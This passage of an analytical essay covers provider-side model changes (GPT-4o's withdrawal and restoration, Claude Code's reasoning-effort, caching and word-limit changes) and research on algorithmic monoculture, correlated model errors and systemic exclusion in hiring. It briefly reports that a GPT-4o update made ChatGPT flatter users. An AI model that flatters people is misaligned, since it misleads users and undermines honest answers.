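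OpenAI had already removed one model on the list, the GPT-4.5 preview, from the API on 14 July, 24 days before GPT-5 launched. It had announced the retirement in April. On 28 July it also removed a preview of o1, an older reasoning model. Developers who missed those deadlines would have had broken apps at about the time GPT-5 came out, which may explain some of the confusion.

The withdrawal still disrupted work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had lost a working routine, and others who missed GPT-4o's personality. Enterprise and Edu customers had more protection, keeping the old models for 60 days according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* says that when GPT-5 reached these customers on 12 August, administrators could switch several older models back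 on for everyone in their organisation.

Users could see this change because the models disappeared from the menu. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August OpenAI had restored it for all paying users. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their workflows. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told an interviewer that OpenAI now had to give people "some level of predictability".

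OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, after giving 15 days' notice (OpenAI, 2026). By then only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day. The API again did not change.

Some organisations build tools inside ChatGPT using *custom GPTs*, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. A company might set one up to draft contracts or sort enquiries. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs on a retired model move automatically to the closest newer one, though business customers could keep GPT-4o in theirs until 3 April 2026. The tool keeps working, but its owner may never test it on the new model. The same can happen when a provider redirects an API name.

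### Anthropic's Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. In March and April 2026 its users complained that it had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. The model's weights and the API did not change.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April, after 34 days, the company restored the high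 default. Anthropic knew what it had changed, so the delay had little to do with detection. The company needed a month of complaints to decide that the faster responses weren't worth the loss in capability.

The caching bug was a mistake. While Claude works on a task it writes out its reasoning, and Claude Code sends that reasoning back with each later request so the model can see why it made its earlier edits. To avoid reprocessing the long history each time, Anthropic keeps a *cache* of the processing already done, which empties after a period of inactivity. Engineers reasoned that if someone returned after more than an hour, Anthropic would have to reprocess the history anyway, so Claude Code could drop the old reasoning once and send less text.

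In the version that Anthropic released on 26 March, Claude Code dropped the old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to fix a payment error, and Claude renames a function. Two turns later the new name is still in the code, but the reason for it is gone from the history, so Claude may undo the change or repeat it. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was mid-step, even the reasoning for that step disappeared. The altered history also no longer matched the cache, so each request needed more processing. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than they expected.

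The bug got through human and automated code review and several kinds of testing because it appeared only in sessions left idle. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested versions built for outside users. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, only Opus 4.7 found the bug, and it did so when it had enough of the surrounding code.

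On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make it briefer. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between *tool calls* (requests to open a file or run a program) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation, the limits had lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

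The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not name that evaluation or say how much its results vary from run to run. But a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so a limit on words could plausibly limit its reasoning too. A supplier that tells a model to justify each applicant's score in one short sentence risks limiting the model's reasoning in the same way.

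At least one of the three changes was active on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so no single cause was clear from the complaints. As in 2025, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It says users made the fixes possible by sending specific, reproducible examples.

Companies that called Claude directly through the API were not affected, but those that used the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building AI agents, may have been. Anthropic lists the kit among the affected products but does not say how many organisations had built on it or which of the three changes reached them.

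### How long the faults lasted, and who found them

The table counts days from the start of each change. Its layers are Abraham and Bucknall's: model (the weights), system (the software around the weights) and surface (the product people see).

| Change | Layer | Announced at the time? | Who noticed first | Detection | Repair | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Model | Only in a vague note | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring | 3 days | About day 5 | ChatGPT users; probably API customers on one alias |
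| Claude routing fault, August 2025 | System | No | Users | Over 3 weeks | Day 30; day 42 for full rollout, later on Bedrock | API, Bedrock and Vertex customers; Claude Code users |
| Claude corrupted text, August 2025 | System | No | Users | Within 8 days | Day 8 | Users of Anthropic's own API |
| Claude sampling fault, August 2025 | System | No | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; users for Opus 3 | Within about 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | About day 10 for Haiku 3.5, day 18 for Opus 3 | Users of Anthropic's own API |
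| Older models withdrawn, August 2025 | Surface | Yes, on the day | Users | Immediate | Day 5, for paying users | ChatGPT users |
| Claude Code reasoning effort, March 2026 | Surface | Yes, in the product | Users | Soon after release | Day 34 | Claude Code, Cowork and Agent SDK users |
| Claude Code caching bug, March 2026 | System | No notice mentioned | Users | Over a week | Day 15 | Claude Code, Cowork and Agent SDK users |
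| Claude Code word limits, April 2026 | System | No notice mentioned | Users complained; Anthropic's tests found the cause | Within 4 days | Day 4 | Claude Code, Cowork and Agent SDK users |

Changes that everyone could see ended soonest. OpenAI acted within days when ChatGPT started flattering people, and within a day when a popular model disappeared from the menu. Faults that affected a small share of requests, or only sessions left idle for an hour, lasted for weeks. The word limits are an exception, probably because Anthropic's engineers were already looking for problems when they introduced the limits. Eight changes at two companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a fault in 0.8% of requests produces few complaints, which look like bad luck.

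Users are listed as the first to notice the fault in nearly every row, partly because companies write postmortems when customers are angry. A fault that a provider catches quickly may get only a sentence in the release notes. This happened in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini after less than a week because its automated monitoring had picked up a rise in flagged content. Such monitoring works for things a company already measures, and OpenAI was not measuring flattery in April 2025.

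A smaller OpenAI mistake lasted longer than the flattery did. On 10 January 2026 the company shortened the thinking time for two of GPT-5.2's settings in ChatGPT and accidentally shortened a third, called Extended. It restored that setting 25 days later, on 4 February, and explained the error in an entry dated that day. After the flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to tell users about even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, but it can't announce changes it doesn't know it has made.

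All these complaints came from people who could read the model's answers. ChatGPT users could see the flattery, and programmers could see that Claude's work no longer followed from its earlier steps. A recruiter who sees only a score, such as 64, has much less evidence that something is wrong, so a similar fault in decision software could last longer than any in the table.

### How far the changes reached other organisations

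The server faults of 2025 are the strongest evidence that one provider's mistake can alter results for many organisations at once. The faults reached customers' software through Anthropic's API, and the routing fault also reached it through two other companies' clouds. Anthropic reports what share of requests and of Claude Code users were affected, but not how many organisations.

The other cases mostly involve the providers' own products. The GPT-5 launch interrupted the work of many ChatGPT users, but it did not remove models from software built on the API. The flattering update would count as a change across organisations if someone confirmed that it went out under the API alias. OpenAI has since made joint releases of this kind, changing the style of its Instant models in both ChatGPT and the API on 10 February and 28 May 2026. The Claude Code changes could have spread to an unknown number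 of companies through the Agent SDK.

OpenAI's postmortem of May 2025 and Anthropic's postmortems of September 2025 and April 2026 do not report that an update changed any organisation's decisions about hiring, lending or insurance claims. This is weak evidence that no such decisions changed, because a provider handles requests and answers and generally does not learn whom its customers interviewed or refused a loan. Anthropic's engineers also could not freely read users' conversations, including those that had gone wrong.

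An employer or lender that used Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in the last week of August 2025 could have checked its decisions by running that week's cases again after the repairs, several times each to allow for random variation, and counting how many results changed. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4 from its API, so this comparison would now be much harder.

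## When does sharing one model make outcomes worse?

Suppose each of the twenty employers wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and a qualified applicant applies to all twenty. On average, that applicant will get two wrongful rejections, whether the employers use twenty unrelated models or the same one. But the chance of being wrongly rejected by all twenty rises from 0.1^20, which is effectively zero, if the employers' errors are independent, to 10% if they all use one model that gives the same answer every time.

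Among 1,000 such applicants there would be about 2,000 wrongful rejections on average whether or not the model is shared, but sharing it concentrates them on fewer people. With unrelated models, about 880 people are wrongly rejected at least once, most of them no more than three times. With a single model, 100 people are wrongly rejected twenty times each and the other 900 never are.

Researchers use *algorithmic monoculture* to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared parts, and *systemic exclusion* to mean that every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that the distribution of acceptances matters because a first acceptance usually helps a person far more than a second.

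Real markets fall between the two extremes, but even a small overlap in errors matters a great deal. If the twenty models were independent except that all of them misread the CVs of the same 1% of qualified applicants, about 1% of qualified applicants would be rejected everywhere. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of the risk, which depends more on *error correlation*, the degree to which systems err on the same cases.

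### Why a more accurate tool can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers themselves can be worse off when they share a tool, even if it is the best one available.

In one theoretical model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms cannot see each candidate's true value. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to any firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Social welfare is the combined true value of the two hires.

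This invented example uses the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking in the paper, with three candidates worth 30, 20 and 10. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.175 for the algorithm. Each evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

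| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 22.41 | 22.29 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 22.77 | 22.36 |

A firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each gets 22.36 on average, compared with 22.41 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The loss comes from the second hire, because once the first firm has taken the top name on the shared list, the second firm gets that list's second choice, with whatever mistakes the ranking contains. If the second firm had an independent list, it would often still get its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill. Under the conditions of their theorem, the committee does better if it ranks the remaining candidates afresh the next day than if it takes the second name on its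 original list.

The general proof requires two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. The second is that the firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. U_A and U_H are the average value of the first hire when the first firm uses the algorithm or its own (human) evaluator, respectively. U_AH is the average value of the second hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used its own evaluator, and U_AA, U_HA and U_HH follow the same pattern.

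1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own evaluator. This follows from the first condition.
2. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better with the algorithm. So at some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent: U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.
3. The left side of that equation is social welfare when both firms use the algorithm. When both use their own evaluators, social welfare is U_H + U_HH.
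4. By the second condition, U_HH is greater than U_AH. Social welfare is therefore higher with two evaluators, even though the algorithm is more accurate than either.
5. If the algorithm improves very slightly from that point, both firms strictly prefer it, and social welfare is still lower than it would be with two evaluators.

The effect is often small. The loss is about 0.25% in my example and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. In another of their examples, with three firms, the average value of each firm's hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Their conditions also fail under some models of ranking errors, such as the Plackett–Luce model, where sharing makes no difference. If the algorithm is much better than the evaluators, both firms gain by sharing it.

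Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that the danger is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) reports a later result that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible social welfare is at most twice what their own choices produce. The reasoning is that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But a firm can respond this way only if it knows that its rivals share its tool, and the twenty employers don't know that they share one.

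### What an update adds

Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that sharing an algorithm can make outcomes worse even without a shock. The algorithm's accuracy never changes in their model. Their theorem is therefore about the harm from sharing, and an update is a separate problem.

When employers share a model, one update can change the error rate at all of them at once. Suppose each of the twenty employers has its own model, and one of those models gets worse, wrongly rejecting 15% of qualified applicants instead of 10%. The expected number of wrongful rejections per applicant rises from 2 to 2.05, and still almost nobody is rejected everywhere. If all twenty share the model that gets worse, the number rejected everywhere rises from 100 to 150 in every 1,000 on the same day. An improvement spreads just as fast. If the shared model's error rate instead falls from 10% to 5%, the number rejected everywhere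 falls from 100 to 50, and the other 50 are accepted everywhere.

An update can also change which people a model rejects without changing its error rate. Suppose the shared model still wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, but its new errors are independent of its old ones. Of the 100 people it used to reject everywhere, 90 are now accepted everywhere, and 90 others are rejected instead. A supplier that measured only accuracy would miss this change, because accuracy would be 90% both before and after the update.

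This reshuffling has an advantage for people who apply again later. Without the update, the same 100 people would be shut out in both rounds, whereas with it only 10 are shut out both times, although 190 are shut out at least once. Hedden and Raghavan make the related point that a single algorithm need not exclude the same people year after year if its rankings change. Real updates probably keep many of the old errors, so the reshuffling would be less complete than in this example. It also does little for someone who applied to all twenty employers in the round that shut them out.

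### Measuring whether failures fall on the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how much failures concentrate on the same individuals, which they call *outcome homogenization*. It compares the observed rate of failure by every system with the rate that independent errors would produce:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (the systems' failure rates multiplied together)

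H is the rate of shared failures divided by the rate that chance predicts. If two employers each misjudge 10% of applicants independently, they would both misjudge 1% of them, and H is 1. If they share a model, they both misjudge the same 10%, so H is 10.

The measure is designed to separate overlap from accuracy, so it can be misleading on its own. If the shared model improved until it erred on only 1% of people, H would rise to 100, even though a tenth as many people would be shut out. The number of people affected has to be reported alongside H.

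Toups and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in commercial services, using a 2020 to 2022 audit of nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit tested recognition of speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of text. On one set of 2,000 spoken commands, the three speech systems got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misunderstood about 2.7% of the same recordings. In fact all three misunderstood 12.9%, so H was nearly 5. In each of the eleven datasets, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

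Some of that overlap may come from the cases themselves, since a muffled recording is hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found that they could fit their data without any other link between systems if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times harder than average, which they considered rather extreme. Two employers with 10% error rates would then both misjudge about 3.1% of applicants, three times the rate expected by chance, even if they shared nothing. But difficulty isn't always a property of the case, since a case can be hard for every model only because the models learned from similar data.

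*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) extends this objection to research on monoculture in general. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected and on which models and questions one compared. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If some questions are easier than others, the expected figure is higher. An H above 1 therefore shows that failures coincide, but not that a shared model caused them to.

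Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested the cause more directly by varying what systems had in common. In one set of experiments, they trained models to predict outcomes such as credit risk, employment and health insurance. They trained some groups of models on the same records and others on different records from the same source. The models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although accuracy was almost identical under both approaches. The overlap in failures was larger for individuals than for racial groups, where it was close to chance, so a fairness test that compares only groups could miss it.

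The results for shared *foundation models*, large models that people adapt to many tasks, were mixed. In a test of predicting whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces, systems built on the same image model, CLIP, failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the systems built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

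In the tests on text, failures overlapped most when the foundation model's weights were left unchanged and only a small classifier was trained on top. Retraining all the weights reduced the overlap, but a third method, which left 99.92% of the weights unchanged, produced about as little overlap as retraining everything. The share of weights that two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

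The screening products in the hiring example change only the instructions, not the provider's weights, so they are most like the systems with the greatest overlap. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers used much smaller models from before 2023 and their systems performed different tasks, whereas the twenty employers are all scoring applicants.

### Better models can keep failing the same people

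When a model improves, the people whom every system fails may benefit less than others, even though they have the most to gain. Toups and colleagues examined each case in which a commercial system's accuracy had risen by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, 27% of the mistakes the system could have fixed were ones that both competing systems also made, compared with only 10% of the mistakes it did fix.

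Amazon's sentiment system improved between 2020 and 2021, but the number of texts that Amazon's, Google's and Baidu's systems all got wrong stayed the same. The error rate of Amazon's system on a set of 12,000 texts fell by 2.5 percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of the texts it newly got right were ones that the other two systems already classified correctly. It also corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three had got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that the other two were already getting wrong.

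This is close to the second kind of update described above, in which the people affected change but the total doesn't. An accurate announcement of Amazon's improvement in accuracy would not have revealed this. These systems are old, and they classify speech, faces and text rather than people. Still, a provider that tests only its own model cannot know which of its remaining mistakes its competitors also make.

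People's mistakes can overlap more than models' mistakes do. On 656 images of skin lesions, Toups and colleagues found more overlap between the mistakes of two dermatologists than between those of two models. But the models' shared failures were 8.2% above the chance level for the darkest skin tones and 1.5% below it for the lightest, while the dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with non-native accents. The rate of 10^-20 calculated at the start of this section therefore makes unrelated decision-makers look safer than any real group of them would be.

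### When the number of places is fixed

The opening calculation also leaves out competition. An employer that rejects one qualified person usually hires another. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled this competition and found that sharing an algorithm can leave applicants better off on average.

In one model of hiring, many firms compete for applicants, each applicant has a favourite firm, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. Each firm sees a score equal to the applicant's true value plus random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score for an applicant; otherwise, each firm's score has its own error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level that fills the jobs.

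The same number of people get jobs whether firms share an algorithm (monoculture) or score applicants independently. If 1,000 people apply for 500 openings, 500 go without a job either way, though monoculture changes which 500. Under monoculture, anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so they can take a job at their favourite. With independent scores, someone might get an offer only from their tenth choice. On average, applicants therefore end up at firms they like better when the firms share an algorithm.

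Firms and some strong applicants do worse when firms share a score. With 25 independent scores, a strong applicant who is unlucky at one firm will probably be lucky at another. As the number of firms with independent scores grows, only the best applicants get hired, provided that very large scoring errors are rare enough. A shared score gives each applicant only one draw, so a weaker applicant with a lucky score gets a job instead of a strong applicant with an unlucky one. A shared score also makes some applicants more likely to get their first choice but less likely to get any job, and whether they would prefer that depends on how much risk they can bear.

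Peng and Garg found another advantage in monoculture. Extra applications improve an applicant's chances when firms' scores are independent, but not when every firm uses the same score. People with more money and time can send more applications. In American college admissions in 2021–22, applicants who submitted 15 or more applications through a common online system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

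All this depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan, who defend monoculture on similar grounds, accept that the result changes if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Independent scores then give people more chances to pass, and more of them do. An employer filling a set number of posts has a fixed number of places, but a bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score doesn't, and neither does an insurer that pays every claim its software finds valid. If a shared error leads such a bank to reject someone, it doesn't have to lend the money to another applicant, so nobody else's gain offsets the loss.

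Interviews fall in between. Suppose the same 100 people apply to all twenty employers, and each employer interviews 30. With one shared ranking, the same 30 people get all 600 interviews and the other 70 get none. With independent rankings, each person gets six interviews on average, and the chance of getting none is below 0.1%. But if each employer has one vacancy, twenty people get jobs either way. Hedden and Raghavan argue that the number of people who get jobs is what counts, since an interview that doesn't lead to a job is often worth little. They are mainly responding to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who holds that being considered by a person is itself the opportunity and proposes that firms make some screening decisions at random.

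I find Hedden and Raghavan persuasive that sharing one model would have little effect on unemployment. They concede that firms competing for the same few candidates could leave some posts unfilled, but they expect this effect to be small. Their argument is less reassuring for a nurse whose foreign certificate the model undervalues. Unemployment doesn't rise, because somebody else gets each job, but the nurse still loses out at every employer that uses the model.

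The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that nobody may ever discover a model's mistake. If every employer uses a model that wrongly rejects nurses with a particular certificate, none of them sees how well those nurses work. If the employers used twenty different models, one might hire such a nurse and find out. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever had done better so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw all earlier results than when separate groups saw only their own, because an unlucky start could put everybody off the better option at once.

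### What happened with real hiring software

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions that software from one company, pymetrics, made for 156 employers. The company gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to these employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. On average, these models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because employers rarely look at those applicants again. An applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so several employers' models could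 assess the same person using the same results.

About 10% of people who applied for four positions were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent, at a rate of 41.8% for each position, the figure would have been about 3%. About 4% of those who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any, which is also more than independent rejections would produce. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 applicants. Only 522 applicants in the data applied for exactly ten positions, so 4% of them is about 21 people.

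The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few people had applied to two employers that shared a model. Most of the overlap the researchers measured came from different models evaluating the same game results.

The researchers also tested what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, by running 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The experiment was possible because pymetrics could rerun its old models and get the same answers, which an employer using a retired language model couldn't do.

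For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every employer matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers take this as a sign that the overlap at pymetrics may be distinctive of having one company assess everybody. I think the comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones will fail at many employers even if each employer judges them separately. The pymetrics study has no independent measure of its applicants' ability, so it can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

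The researchers recommend that government agencies monitor how common algorithmic monoculture is in hiring. American agencies collect figures on the make-up of large employers' workforces, but these don't track individual applicants across employers. Counting vendors wouldn't be enough either, because models from one company can differ in whom they reject, and models from different companies can reject the same people.

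The pymetrics software scored games, so its numbers don't apply to language models reading CVs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tests such models on hiring decisions and finds a similar pattern. It compares *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, with models that *post-training* has since turned into useful assistants. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their skills and experience. It also raised the rate of systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%, with rates ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

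Part of that increase may come from models getting better at recognising weak applicants, which would make them agree more often about whom to reject. The gap between groups is harder to explain that way, and *Monocultural Biases* attributes it to a new bias that the models share. Providers often release updates that change only post-training, as DeepSeek did when it replaced its V4-Flash preview in July 2026. Such an update could improve each employer's choices and still leave more people with no offers.

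### Can models trained on the same data fail separately?

If shared training data causes models to be wrong about the same people, a provider might try to train several models whose mistakes differ. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study mathematically whether a training method can use a single dataset to produce several models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same person. They call it a *conjunctive error* when every model is wrong about a person.

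With enough data, training each model on a separate dataset makes it less likely that they all err on the same applicant. If a method errs on a certain applicant 10% of the time, the chance that three models trained on three separate datasets all err is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. This takes three times as much data as training one model.

Whether a provider can avoid this depends on where the mistake comes from. Sometimes the data lacks the necessary information. Suppose one training record in 1,000 concerns a nurse with the foreign certificate. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such nurse, and then every model trained on it may reject these nurses, however many models there are. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, keeping the conjunctive error for a person below a small number γ requires an amount of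 data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Getting the risk down to one in 10,000 would then take about twice as much extra data as getting it down to one in 100.

Other mistakes come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts from. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can help in these cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that the conjunctive error shrinks exponentially with the number of runs if the training method is *replicable*, meaning that with the same random numbers it usually produces the same model even from a different sample of data. A replicable method can still produce different models when the random numbers change.

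These theorems concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, and the lower bound describes a worst case, so they don't predict how a large language model would behave. They do distinguish two faults that would look the same to the nurse. Retraining might fix one, but fixing the other requires records of nurses like her. In either case, twenty employers that call one snapshot all rely on a single training run, so a twenty-first employer using that snapshot gives the nurse no new chance.

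## Can the risk be spread across suppliers, or insured?

A company can add a second model to depend less on the first, or buy insurance against the cost of a mistake. Both remedies rely on averaging. One bad result matters less among many, provided that the others don't go bad at the same time.

### Why adding more firms stops helping

Suppose n firms each face an uncertain loss every year. Write σ² for the variance of one firm's loss, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, and assume that it is the same for every firm. Write ρ for the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss is then

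σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

The variance of the total loss is the sum of one σ² term for each firm and one ρσ² term for each ordered pair of different firms. With 100 firms, there are 100 σ² terms and 9,900 ρσ² terms. Dividing their sum by 100² gives the formula for the variance of the average loss.

If 100 firms face unrelated losses, each with variance σ², the variance of their average loss is 0.01σ². If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.307σ², about thirty times as much. With 1,000 firms, the variance falls to 0.001σ² for unrelated losses but only to 0.3007σ² for correlated ones.

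The second term, ρ, doesn't contain n, so adding firms to the pool doesn't shrink it. The losses specific to each firm tend to cancel out, because one firm's bad year coincides with another's good one. The rest of the loss is common to all the firms, so averaging doesn't reduce it. When ρ is 0.3, a pool of any size is no steadier than a pool of three or four independent firms.

Without public data on insurance claims, outsiders can't estimate ρ for losses that AI models cause. Researchers have instead measured how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

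### How alike are different companies' models?

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The second contains another 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate each of 60 CVs against each of 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

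Two models that both get a question wrong can still choose different wrong answers. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, the tested models agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

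Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The 60% is also only how often the models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. This measure is no use for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview someone, because two models that are both wrong always agree.

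The CV ratings are closer to the hiring example. Kim and colleagues measured a model's error as the gap between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. By the variance formula, averaging two such models removes 17.5% of the error variance, whereas averaging two independent models removes half. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in the human rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

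Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes than pairs from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. If two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement was about 13.5 points higher, even if they came from different companies. This makes it harder to spread the risk by adding a second model, because the most accurate candidates are also the most likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

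Kim and colleagues then simulated what this would do to job applicants. In each simulated market, every employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. If twenty employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all twenty used the same model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

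When each employer used a model chosen at random from the 20 models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview from any of twenty employers. That is about the share that would get no interview from five or six employers choosing independently. The share was higher when the employers all used models from one company, or when each used the latest model from one of five companies, but the increase was small compared with the effect of sharing a single model. Some of the applicants who got no interview were probably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate.

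In a further simulation, each employer had one job to fill. Among the markets that used language models, the one with a single shared model was the worst at getting the best-rated applicants hired. The latest models did best, ahead of models chosen at random. They made more similar mistakes, but they were accurate enough to make up for it. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, a shared model also had two advantages for applicants. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better, and sending many applications made less difference. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times if employers ranked people at random.

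Forecasting offers another test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

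Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Two people who know nothing about the questions and each type a random number between 0 and 1 would also make correlated errors. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the guesses have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the two people's errors is then 1/4 divided by the sum of 1/4 and 1/12, which is 0.75, almost as high as the correlation between the models' errors, even though the guesses are unrelated.

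The figure is still useful to someone deciding whether to consult three models instead of one. With ρ at 0.77, averaging three forecasts leaves about 85% of the error variance of a single model. Three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports. Much of the remaining error may come from events nobody could have foreseen.

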